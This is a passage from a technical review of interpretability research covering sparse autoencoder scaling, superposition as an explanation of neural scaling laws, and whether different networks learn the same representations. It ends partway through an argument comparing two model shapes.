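Templeton and colleagues found a systematic relationship between how common a concept is and how large a dictionary must be to have a latent for it, which offers some support for the first step. The exponents are also somewhat consistent with each other. If features differ in strength, a feature's contribution to the error depends on its mean squared activation, which in Peter and Søgaard's SAEs falls with an exponent of 1.03 to 1.27. Subtracting 1 puts a between 0.03 and 0.27, a range that includes the error exponents from GPT-4 and from the text embeddings. But the range is wide, and nobody measured both exponents on the same activations.

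Michaud and colleagues take Gemma Scope's slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 to imply an a of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1+a), which would make a −0.43 and −0.26. The sum of the frequencies would then grow without limit as more features are included. That can't be right, because the sum equals the average number of features present on a token. Either the true frequencies fall faster at some higher rank, or the latents do not match the features one for one.

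The exponent's dependence on k is a more basic problem for the simple model, in which the language model's features determine the exponent. The measured exponent goes from −0.16 to −0.25 as k rises from 32 to 256, although the language model and its features stay the same. The simple model also has no floor in the reconstruction error.

### When one feature uses thousands of latents

An SAE can use varying numbers of latents to represent a feature manifold, such as the circle for days of the week. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle. With more latents, each one covered a shorter arc, and the total loss kept falling slightly until dozens of latents covered the circle.

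Suppose, then, that the loss on a feature with nᵢ latents falls as nᵢ to the power −β. The SAE has to minimise the sum of pᵢ·nᵢ^−β with N latents in total. At the best allocation, one more latent would help every feature equally, so pᵢ·nᵢ^−(1+β) is the same for all of them. This gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+a)/(1+\beta)}$$

If β is larger than a, the loss on each feature levels off quickly. The number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N, and the loss falls as N to the power −a, as before. If β is smaller than a, most new latents go to the common features. The loss falls as N to the power −β, and the number of features with at least one latent grows only as N to the power (1+β)/(1+a). With a = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would cover only five times as many features.

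One manifold is enough to cause this. In a simulation with a = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold and all the others simple. When β was much smaller than a, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The loss follows a power law whether a larger SAE is finding new features or splitting old ones, so we can't use a clean scaling law to distinguish the two.

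To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial manifolds. On the surfaces of spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider this levelling off the strongest argument that manifolds are harmless, because real features vary in strength, as Engels and colleagues saw in their circular features.

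Michaud and colleagues also checked whether real SAEs use thousands of latents to cover one manifold, which would make many decoder directions nearly identical to their neighbours. In Gemma Scope SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, few directions were that close. One SAE with 262,000 latents had between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine similarity with the nearest other direction was above 0.97, but in each case the neighbour was dead. Near-duplicates were more common in an SAE trained on the image classifier InceptionV1, but these might cover manifolds or simply be redundant. The researchers leave the question open because they don't know the true feature frequencies or the shapes of real manifolds.

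### Is a latent a feature?

The derivation assumes that each latent belongs to a single feature. In *feature splitting*, several latents in a larger SAE divide up what one latent covers in a smaller SAE. O'Neill and colleagues matched each direction in a larger dictionary to the most similar one in a smaller dictionary, and found that latents for narrower topics had replaced broad ones. Templeton and colleagues' dictionary of one million latents has a latent for popular tourist attractions, while their dictionary of 34 million has one for the Golden Gate Bridge alone. Larger dictionaries also contain latents for concepts that smaller ones lack.

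Feature splitting weakens the argument that a power law must be real because it appears at every SAE size. If every latent in an SAE split into s equally common pieces, each piece would be s times rarer than the original latent and its rank number would be s times larger. The plot would keep exactly the same exponent, even though the SAE had learned no new features.

*Feature absorption* also distorts frequencies. Suppose that whenever a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, the features for "tourist attraction" and "Golden Gate Bridge" are both present at strength 1, in perpendicular directions. With a separate latent for each feature, the penalty is 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the activation equally well at strength 1.41, with a penalty of 1.41λ. If the SAE instead fixes the number of active latents, merging the two lets another latent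 activate. Training therefore favours a bridge latent that also represents "tourist attraction", and the general latent doesn't activate on mentions of the bridge.

The general latent then looks rarer than the feature it seems to represent. If tourist attractions occur on 1 per cent of tokens, and specific latents absorb the most famous ones, which occur on 0.6 per cent, the general latent is active on only 0.4 per cent. A larger dictionary has more of these specific latents, so common latents should lose more of their activity and the frequency curve should flatten. The slope in Gemma Scope does flatten, from −0.74 with 16,000 latents to −0.57 with 32,000, but two SAEs are too few to show that absorption is the cause.

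Some of the most common latents may not represent features. In Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, several of the ten most common latents had a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction, and the less common latent in each pair never seemed to mean anything. The researchers suspect a training failure in which the less common latent cancels false activations of the more common one. Researchers would have to know which features the activations contain to correct a frequency curve for splitting, absorption and faulty latents, but they train SAEs because they don't know this.

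## Does superposition explain why larger language models have lower loss?

Larger SAEs have lower error, and larger language models have lower loss. A language model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted this loss with a formula that reduces to a plain power law of the number of weights N when training data are unlimited. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, added a constant and gave the number of training tokens D its own term. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, write the second formula as

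$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A later re-analysis of the Chinchilla results put α at 0.35, so doubling the number of weights removes about 22 per cent of the middle term. A theory of scaling should explain why the middle term follows a power law and why the exponent has that value.

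### A toy model with unequal features

Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore propose in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that much of a language model's loss comes from interference between features, which shrinks as activations get wider. They adapted Elhage and colleagues' toy network, which compresses n features into m dimensions and reconstructs them with a ReLU. In their version, all features are equally important, but some are much more common than others. Each active feature has a random strength between 0 and 2, and on average one feature is active per input. The largest experiments had 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions.

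In the original toy model, the data determined how much superposition formed. Liu, Liu and Gore control it independently of the data, using weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Enough decay produces weak superposition, in which the vectors of rare features shrink to zero and only about m features keep a direction. With negative decay, each step pushes every feature's vector towards length 1, which produces strong superposition, where all n features stay in the network and have to overlap.

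Under weak superposition, the loss comes from features that have no direction. If the network stores the m most common features perfectly and ignores the rest, and feature i is active with probability pᵢ, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac43 \sum_{i>m} p_i \;\propto\; m^{-(a-1)} \qquad \text{if } p_i \propto i^{-a},\ a>1$$

where 4/3 is the average squared strength of an active feature. This is the same sum as in the derivation of the SAE scaling law, except that a now stands for the whole frequency exponent. The width exponent is therefore a − 1, and if the frequencies don't follow a power law, the loss doesn't either.

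Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference, and each feature adds error to the others roughly in proportion to their squared overlap. When there are many more features than dimensions, the Welch bound puts the smallest achievable squared overlap at about 1/m, whatever the feature frequencies are. For a = 1.2, the two regimes compare as follows:

| | Weak superposition | Strong superposition |
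|---|---|---|
| Width exponent | 0.2 | 1 |
| Fall in loss when width doubles | 13% | 50% |
| Growth in width that halves the loss | 32 times | 2 times |

At a fixed depth, 32 times the width means about a thousand times as many weights.

The trained networks roughly matched this prediction. Under strong superposition, the measured width exponent was 1.0 ± 0.1 for power-law frequencies with a = 1.2, 1.01 ± 0.05 for frequencies that fall exponentially with rank, and 0.89 ± 0.05 for frequencies that fall linearly with rank. Under weak superposition, only the power-law frequencies gave a power-law loss.

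### What the toy model leaves unproved

Steeper frequencies raise the exponent above 1 under strong superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore summarise their measurements with the rule

$$\text{width exponent} \approx \max\{1,\ 2(a-1)\}$$

so a = 1.8 would give 1.6. The second term has a partial explanation. At most about m²/2 vectors can all have equal, small overlaps in m dimensions. Rarer features beyond that number crowd together, and their total frequency falls as m to the power −2(a − 1).

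But the two sources of error add up, and as m grows, a sum of two power laws follows the one that falls more slowly. We would therefore expect the smaller exponent, but the experiments gave the larger one. Liu, Liu and Gore suggest that when feature frequencies fall off steeply, training adapts by protecting the most common features. They acknowledge that they observed this rule without deriving it, and that they can't predict where the loss switches from one term to the other. In toy networks wide enough for m²/2 to exceed the number of features, the exponent for steep frequencies was smaller than the rule predicts.

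How overlap affects loss also depends on how the network reads its features. Shi and colleagues calculate the error for linear readouts of n features with equal variance. If the network reads each feature along the direction that stores it, as the toy model does, the error is proportional to n(n − m)/m. For 50,000 features, going from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halves the error. With the best separately trained readout, the error is proportional to n − m, and the same doubling lowers it by only 2 per cent. A ReLU changes both figures, so this analysis doesn't refute the toy result, but it shows that squared overlaps can halve while the loss barely changes.

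A network may also move from weak to strong superposition as it widens. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that the toy model has a critical width. Below it, many features have vectors close to zero, and the loss depends only weakly on width, and the data determine how. Above it, every feature has a vector and the loss falls as 1/m. Any claim about language models therefore requires establishing which regime they are in.

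### Four families of language models

To apply the theory to real models, Liu, Liu and Gore treat each token in the vocabulary as a feature. A language model's output matrix has one vector per token. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, while the activations have at most a few thousand dimensions. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with roughly 100 million to 70 billion weights. No token's vector had shrunk to zero, so they conclude that the models are in strong superposition.

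They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0$$

with one C and one exponent for all the models, and a separate constant L₀ for each pairing of family and text. The exponent came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla they inferred a value instead of measuring it. In that family the number of weights grows as width to the power 2.52, so a loss exponent of 0.35 for weights corresponds to 2.52 × 0.35 = 0.88 for width, with an uncertainty of 0.06.

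Both numbers are close to 1 and far from what weak superposition predicts. For token frequencies, a is about 1, so the width exponent under weak superposition would be zero. The loss would still fall with width, but only as the logarithm of n/m, which isn't a power law.

The overlaps are weaker evidence. The average squared cosine between token vectors fell roughly as 1/m, though Liu, Liu and Gore found the data too noisy to fit a line. Random directions have an average squared cosine of exactly 1/m, so the result is compatible with the theory but would also hold in an untrained model.

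### Tokens, constants and depth

Tokens are a convenient stand-in for features because we can count them, but a model also has many other features, whose number and frequencies are unknown. A language model needs a vector for every token to be able to output it, so we can't infer much about the other features from the token vectors. If SAE latents are representative of features, the slopes reported so far, between about 0.6 and 1.2, would all give an exponent of 1 under the rule above.

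The subtracted constants are a bigger concern. The fit has 18 parameters, and 16 of them are values of L₀. Only the loss above L₀ roughly halves when width doubles. Some constant is necessary, since Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving it out can make the fitted exponent less than half as large as it should be. But nobody has measured the constants independently, so the exponent is only as reliable as the assumption that L₀ is the same for every model in a family.

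In the Chinchilla family, wider models also have more layers, so the number of weights grows faster than the square of the width. A fit against width alone therefore mixes the effect of width with the effect of the extra layers. Liu, Liu and Gore reply that model builders choose shapes in which the two sources of error are about balanced, so both should fall at a similar rate. This argument supports the exponent, but it also implies that interference causes only part of the loss.

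Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, separated the effects of width and depth. They refitted about 200 Chinchilla results, reconstructed from the published paper, with separate power laws for width, depth and data. The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08 and the depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3. This answers much of the objection about depth, although the formula has seven free parameters. Their explanation for depth doesn't involve superposition. In the Pythia models, most middle layers rotate a token's activation by a similar small angle, and successive changes point in nearly unrelated directions. The layers may therefore act like rough estimates whose errors partly cancel.

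We can now estimate how much of the loss superposition would explain if the theory is right. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine the pieces into

$$L - L_0 = \frac{k_1}{\sqrt[3]{D}} + \frac{k_2}{m} + \frac{k_3}{\ell}$$

where ℓ is the number of layers and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are constants. The number of weights is about 12m²ℓ. For a fixed number of weights, the lowest loss comes from making width and depth grow in proportion, so each grows as N to the power 1/3. The loss then falls with an exponent of 1/3, close to the measured 0.35. If researchers also divide their computing budget between weights and data in the best way, the three terms end up in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. So interference would account for a third of the loss that a larger budget can remove, while too little training accounts for half and too few layers for a sixth.

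### Other explanations of the exponent

An older theory, which Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan developed, treats training as curve fitting. Suppose that the data lie near a surface with d dimensions, and that a network with N weights divides the surface into about N patches and fits a flat piece to each. A patch then has a width of about N to the power −1/d. The error of a flat piece grows as the square of its width, and the loss as the square of the error, so

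$$L - E \propto N^{-4/d}$$

An exponent of 0.35 would require a dimension d of about 11. Testing the theory requires measuring d separately, because d can otherwise be chosen afterwards to match the exponent.

Eric Michaud and colleagues propose another theory, in which a network learns discrete skills in order of how often they are useful. The arithmetic is the same as under weak superposition, with skills in place of features and weights in place of dimensions. To get an exponent of 0.35, the frequency with which skills are useful would have to fall as rank to the power −1.35. Here too the exponent comes from the data, and nobody has an independent list of skills.

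Barkeshli and colleagues found evidence against the claim that scaling laws must come from power laws in the data. They trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 nodes with randomly placed links, where neither the nodes nor the steps have power-law frequencies. The loss still fell as a power law of the number of weights, with an average exponent of 1.03, and an exponential curve fitted worse. Their results don't support fixed exponents either. When they trained on text from progressively simpler language models, the exponent for weights changed steadily with the unpredictability of the text.

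An exponent of 1 also has several possible causes. As Liu, Liu and Gore note, theories in which many weights make independent noisy estimates also predict a loss proportional to 1/m, because averaging cancels the noise. These theories apply mainly to networks that are large relative to their training data, which language models probably aren't. Even so, a measured exponent near 1 isn't enough to show that interference is the cause. Shi and colleagues likewise judge that the fits support a link with superposition but don't settle its mechanism.

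### Optimisers and model shape

If geometry fixes the exponent, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) should affect only the constants. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, measured exponents of 0.12 for gradient descent and 0.31 for a more sophisticated optimiser on the same data. But they trained only the last layer of their networks, on artificial data. They also ran gradient descent for a fixed 2,000 steps, while the other method solved the problem directly, so some of the gap may reflect unfinished training.

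*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) found that in a language model with about 100 million weights, loss fell more steeply with data under Muon, a newer optimiser, than under plain gradient descent. Plain gradient descent is a weak baseline, since most language models are trained with AdamW. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) compared AdamW with Muon and a variant of Muon, and found that loss fell with computation at an exponent of about 0.05 for all three. To reach the same loss, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much computation as Muon and 2.01 times as much as the variant. This supports fixed exponents, although 0.05 is far below the 1/6 that Liu and Gore predict. Much of that difference could arise because the fit leaves out the constant.

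Measurements of the best model shape don't match Liu and Gore's formula. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained language models in 152 shapes, at 12 sizes up to 50 million weights. The best depth grew as the number of weights to the power 0.46, which implies a power of about 0.27 for width. The formula gives 1/3 for both. These models are tiny and the formula is meant for large ones, so the mismatch could disappear with size, but that would have to be tested.

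### Measurements that would separate the theories

One useful experiment would be to train models that differ only in width on several artificial languages with different frequency exponents. If the frequency exponent rises from 1.1 to 1.4, strong superposition predicts that the width exponent stays near 1, while weak superposition predicts that it rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The curve-fitting theory predicts a change only if the dimension of the data changes. The random walks with adjustable frequencies built by Barkeshli and colleagues would suit this experiment.

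That experiment can't distinguish interference from averaged noise, since both give an exponent of 1. To tell them apart, researchers need to change the overlaps without changing the width, for example by applying positive or negative weight decay to the token vectors. They would then measure the loss and the average squared overlap, weighted by token frequency. If interference causes the loss, a given reduction in overlap should lower the loss by the same amount whether it came from a wider model or from weight decay.

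Sun and colleagues' models could be used to test whether tokens are the relevant features. The models read text one byte at a time, so their vocabulary has only 256 entries, and a model with 256 or more dimensions can give each entry its own perpendicular direction. If the loss still falls as 1/m beyond that width, with depth held fixed, overlap between tokens can't be the reason. The interference would have to be between other features, and researchers would need to find those features' directions to measure it.

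## Do different networks learn the same representations?

A theory that explains a language model's loss by counting features assumes that the features come from the data. Two networks trained on the same text should then have roughly the same features to store. Interpretability researchers call this claim universality. (Physicists use the word for different systems that share the same large-scale behaviour.) If the claim is true, researchers who work out one model's features also learn a good deal about the next model, and don't have to start again with each one.

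### Units, features and similarities

Two networks can have "the same representation" in at least three senses. First, their single units may match, so that a neuron in one network is active on the same inputs as a neuron in the other. Researchers test this by running both networks on the same inputs and correlating every unit in one with every unit in the other. Second, the networks may have the same features, perhaps along different directions. To test this, researchers find each network's features, for instance with an SAE, and match the two lists. Third, the networks may treat the same inputs as similar, whether or not their units or features match.

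The most widely used index of that kind is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X and Y hold the activations of two layers for the same n inputs, with one row per input and the average row subtracted. In its linear form, which Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use as one of their main measures, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

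where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. It is high when pairs of inputs that have a large dot product in one network also have a large one in the other, and it doesn't change if we rotate either set of activations or multiply it by a constant.

Two networks can have a high CKA without having matching neurons, and vice versa. Suppose the inputs are a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. Network A stores colour as ±2 on one neuron and shape as ±1 on another. Network B has the same activations rotated by 45 degrees. The CKA of A and B is 1, but both of B's neurons mix colour with shape, and A's shape neuron has no close match in B. Network C stores colour as ±1 and shape as ±2. Its neurons match A's with correlations of 1, but the CKA of A and C is only 128/272, or 0.47.

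### How many units match?

Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues tested whether different networks learn the same units in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, then paired units across networks by how strongly their activations correlated. Some units had a close counterpart in every network, but others had none. Often a small group of units in one network spanned the same subspace as a group in another, even though the individual units didn't correspond.

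Wes Gurnee and colleagues repeated the comparison for language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They correlated the activations of neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds (the numbers that fix the random starting weights), using 100 million tokens. Between 1 and 5 per cent of the neurons consistently had a counterpart in the other models. Most of these universal neurons had a clear interpretation.

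For language models, then, the claim about units is false for at least 95 per cent of neurons, even though matches are most likely among neurons in the feed-forward layers. The activation function there acts on each neuron's input separately, so the network can't rotate its features without changing what it computes. In the residual stream, training favours particular axes much less, so two models could store identical features in quite different coordinates.

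### The same features?

In *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on image classifiers, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis. It holds that analogous features form across models and tasks, along with the circuits (groups of connected features) that compute them. Their examples included curve detectors, which they had found in several well-known image networks. They called the claim speculative because a few familiar features are weak evidence about the thousands that nobody had compared.

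Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda tested it in 2023 on a task where the possible features are known in advance. They trained small networks to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle, where doing one after another always gives a third. We can write each element a as a matrix ρ(a), so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for the combined element ab. Each finite group has a short list of basic ways to do this. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks learned such matrices and scored each possible answer c by

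$$\mathrm{trace}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. It is largest when c = ab. All the networks drew on the same list, but networks with different seeds picked different items from it and learned them in a different order. If that holds more widely, a theory could predict which features are available to a network without being able to predict which ones a given network will learn.

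For large language models nobody has such a list, and the usual substitute is an SAE. But SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one feed-forward network of Meta's Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The SAEs shared 30 per cent of their latents. SAEs also differed between seeds in several layers of three language models. Those with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty shared more latents than those that fix the number of active latents. The language model was identical in every run, so the differences come from the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's set of latents should be read as a useful way to divide up activation space, rather than as the list of features the model uses.

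The 30 per cent counts every latent equally, however. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each latent the probability that a similar one reappears in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones contributed little, and most of them responded to rare details of surface form. But they lay in lower-dimensional subspaces that did reappear from run to run, much like the groups of units that Li and colleagues had found ten years earlier. We would expect this if the model uses a plane or a curved feature with no natural axes, because an SAE can then place its latents almost anywhere within it.

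Comparisons between different language models are harder to interpret. Michael Lan and colleagues matched latents from SAEs trained on different models by the correlation of their activations, and reported in 2024 that the matched decoder directions have similar geometry. But matching by correlation selects the latents that agree. The natural baseline is the agreement between two SAEs trained on the same model, since we can't expect SAEs trained on different models to agree more than that.

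### The Platonic hypothesis

The boldest version of universality is about which inputs networks represent as similar. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different modalities, such as images and text, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name compares images and text to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, which are all that the prisoners see of real things.

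Huh and colleagues draw part of their evidence from earlier work. In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi used a learned linear map to join the first layers of one image network to the last layers of another, and found that the combination still worked, especially if the join was early. Others found neurons that respond to the same visual pattern in a range of vision models. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

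Their main experiment compares vision models with language models. They gave images from Wikipedia to a vision model and the images' captions to a language model, then looked up each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. The score, mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, is the average share of neighbours the two models have in common. Language models that predicted text better scored higher against the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Better vision models also matched language models more closely.

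The highest score was 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With 1,024 image-caption pairs, unrelated models would score about 0.01. The best pair of models therefore agreed on an average of 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with most of the differences unexplained.

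They also derive convergence for an idealised case in which a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. Like skip-gram, the network does best when the dot product of two vectors equals their pointwise mutual information plus a constant. If images and texts correspond one to one, they have the same co-occurrence probabilities. A network trained on the images and one trained on the texts then have the same target and end up with the same dot products.

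The derivation requires the one-to-one correspondence, which real images and texts don't have. No photograph corresponds to the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example the authors credit to a reviewer. They therefore expect the amount of information an image and a text share to limit how closely the representations align. In a preliminary test, longer and more detailed captions did raise the alignment score.

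### How much similarity is chance?

Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak trend when they used CKA, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out. Gröger and colleagues then showed that raw similarity scores also depend on the size of the networks.

The first is width. If two sets of activations are independent random noise, with d numbers for each of n inputs, their CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 4,096 numbers per input and 1,024 inputs, that is 0.8, although the two sets are unrelated. Real activations vary along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still tends to rise with width. Neighbour overlap has a chance level of k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, whatever the width.

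Depth also inflates the scores. Since nobody knows which layers should correspond, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that is the highest of 768 scores, and the maximum tends to rise with the number of scores.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong one, repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, and do this many times. If τ is the score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled runs exceed, a raw score s becomes

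$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17, for example.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86, though the trend could still be weak, since a correlation can be high when the slope is shallow. After calibration, this correlation fell to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. As capability increased, the two models' representations became more similar in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

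*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the reported alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations instead of a shared reality. Shuffling also addresses part of this philosophical objection, because accidental similarity would survive the shuffling and the calibration would remove it. But two models could still agree because both track something superficial, such as an article's topic, and no test based on shuffled pairs can rule that out.

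### Three replies

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways at once. CKA is global and depends on distances, while neighbour overlap is local and does not depend on them. To separate these differences, they use the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. Their global score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. This score held up after calibration, rose with model size and correlated at 0.97 with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs.

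They then gave less weight to shared neighbours whose distances differ. At a setting where a 10 per cent difference cuts a link's weight to about 0.4, the neighbour score kept 39 per cent of its value and the tree score kept 35 per cent. At a setting ten times as strict, both kept about 6 per cent. Any mismatch lowers the weight, so some loss is inevitable, but the scores' rise with model size also flattened. You and colleagues conclude that the networks agree on relations at both scales but much less on distances.

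The tree score is weaker evidence of global agreement than it seems. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the models they studied, these links made up about 88 per cent of those the trees shared, so the score mostly measures agreement about nearest neighbours again.

Shi, Han and colleagues also dispute the correction that Gröger and colleagues applied to CKA. The chance level of CKA is highest for layers whose activations vary in many directions. If those layers set the threshold, it can rise faster with model size than the best real match, which may be in other layers. For the LLaMA models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi, Han and colleagues chose a middle layer or the last layer in advance, the trend in CKA with language-model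 size kept its sign after calibration. Both LLaMA correlations are uncertain because there are only four model sizes, but the correction itself could have made the CKA trend disappear. The present evidence doesn't settle whether representations converge globally.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, criticise the neighbour scores. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent. For a photo of a car, these may simply be other cars. In a much larger collection, the nearest image might show a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption might describe the same model of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs, using one vision model and one language model, the overlap between the models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they compared the nearest 1 per cent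 of the collection instead.

Shi, Han and colleagues point out that the measure itself causes some of that fall, because a fixed number of neighbours covers a smaller distance as the dataset grows. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 under the same growth, so the rest of the fall must reflect a real difference in how vision and language models organise fine detail. On ImageNet photographs with long captions, Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between vision models when measured with CKA, which mainly reflects coarse differences. It was only 51 to 58 per cent when measured with an index that compares the full ranking of distances.

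The trend may also be flattening. Koepke and colleagues ran the original test on recent language models and compared the alignment scores with the models' results on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Guessing the newer models' average alignment for each of them would have been more accurate than using the line fitted to the older models. The trend partly continued, though, on the kinds of measure Huh and colleagues had used, such as next-token prediction.

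### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different networks might learn similar representations. A network that has to solve more tasks has fewer ways to solve them all, a larger network is more likely to find the best solution, and training favours simple solutions. None of these reasons predicts how similar two networks should be, or in what respect.

Identifiability results are more exact. They state how far a model's behaviour determines its representations. For language models, the main one follows from the last-layer formula for the next token's probability, where λ(x) is again the vector for the text so far. Suppose models A and B both have d numbers in the last layer and give every token the same probability after every text. Pick a reference token, and put the differences between d other token vectors and the reference into the rows of a square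 matrix G. The log odds of these tokens are equal in the two models, so

$$G_A\,\lambda_A(x) = G_B\,\lambda_B(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda_A(x) = G_A^{-1}G_B\,\lambda_B(x)$$

provided the differences are linearly independent. A single matrix therefore translates B's vectors into A's for every text. Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Durk Kingma published a general version in 2021.

The matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others, so two models with identical behaviour may still have a low CKA. The argument covers only the last layer, and real models never have identical outputs, but it explains why a linear map can connect two networks even when the distances between inputs differ between their representations.

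Shi, Han and colleagues work out what fixes this freedom in a linear autoencoder, a network with an encoder E and decoder W and no ReLU. The output doesn't change if we multiply E by an invertible matrix and W by its inverse. Under idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the quantity

$$E E^\top - W^\top W$$

never changes during training, so the final distances depend on the random starting weights. Two runs then have a CKA below 1, and extra data can't close the gap. Weight decay removes this freedom. In a second model, two networks trained with different contrastive objectives learn the same order of distances but different sizes, which is the pattern Gröger and colleagues found. However, several of the theory's predictions failed in trained networks that don't meet its assumptions.

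Loek van Rossem and Andrew Saxe take a different approach in *When Representations Align* (2024). They ignore the architecture and treat a network as two flexible smooth maps, an encoder from the input to a hidden layer and a decoder from there to the output. For two inputs that are close together, each map acts like a matrix, and training changes the two matrices at certain effective rates. If the weights start near zero, gradient descent keeps the encoder and decoder in balance. We can then solve for the final distance between the two hidden activations:

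$$\lVert \Delta h\rVert^2 = c\,\lVert \Delta x\rVert\,\lVert \Delta y\rVert$$

Here Δx is the difference between the inputs, Δy is the difference between their correct outputs, and c depends on the ratio of the two rates. Two inputs with the same correct output end up with the same activations. If two pairs of inputs are equally far apart, but the correct outputs of the first pair are four times as far apart as those of the second, the first pair's activations end up twice as far apart.

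Apart from c, nothing in the formula depends on the architecture, so the theory predicts that different networks learn the same pattern of distances from the same data. Van Rossem and Saxe found that it described learning in networks with various architectures and activation functions. The theory doesn't derive the effective rates from the architecture, and the formula treats one pair of inputs at a time, although pairs affect each other in a real network. When the starting weights are large, the activations stay closer to their random starting values and the formula fails. The theory also covers only how similarly a network represents different inputs, so it gives no reason to expect matching units or matching SAE latents.

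### Can scaling laws, superposition and universality all be true?

Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, argues that superposition can't be a complete theory of how networks store features if equally good models also learn identical features. The argument starts from a finding by Kaplan and colleagues that a transformer's loss depends mostly on its number of weights and very little on its shape. Katta compares two models with the same number of weights, which is roughly the width squared times the number of layers:

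| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Width | d | 2d |
| Layers | ℓ | ℓ/4 |
| Weights | d²ℓ | d²ℓ |
| Neurons in total | dℓ | dℓ/2 |
| Features in total | F | F |
| Features per neuron | F/(dℓ) | 2F/(dℓ) |

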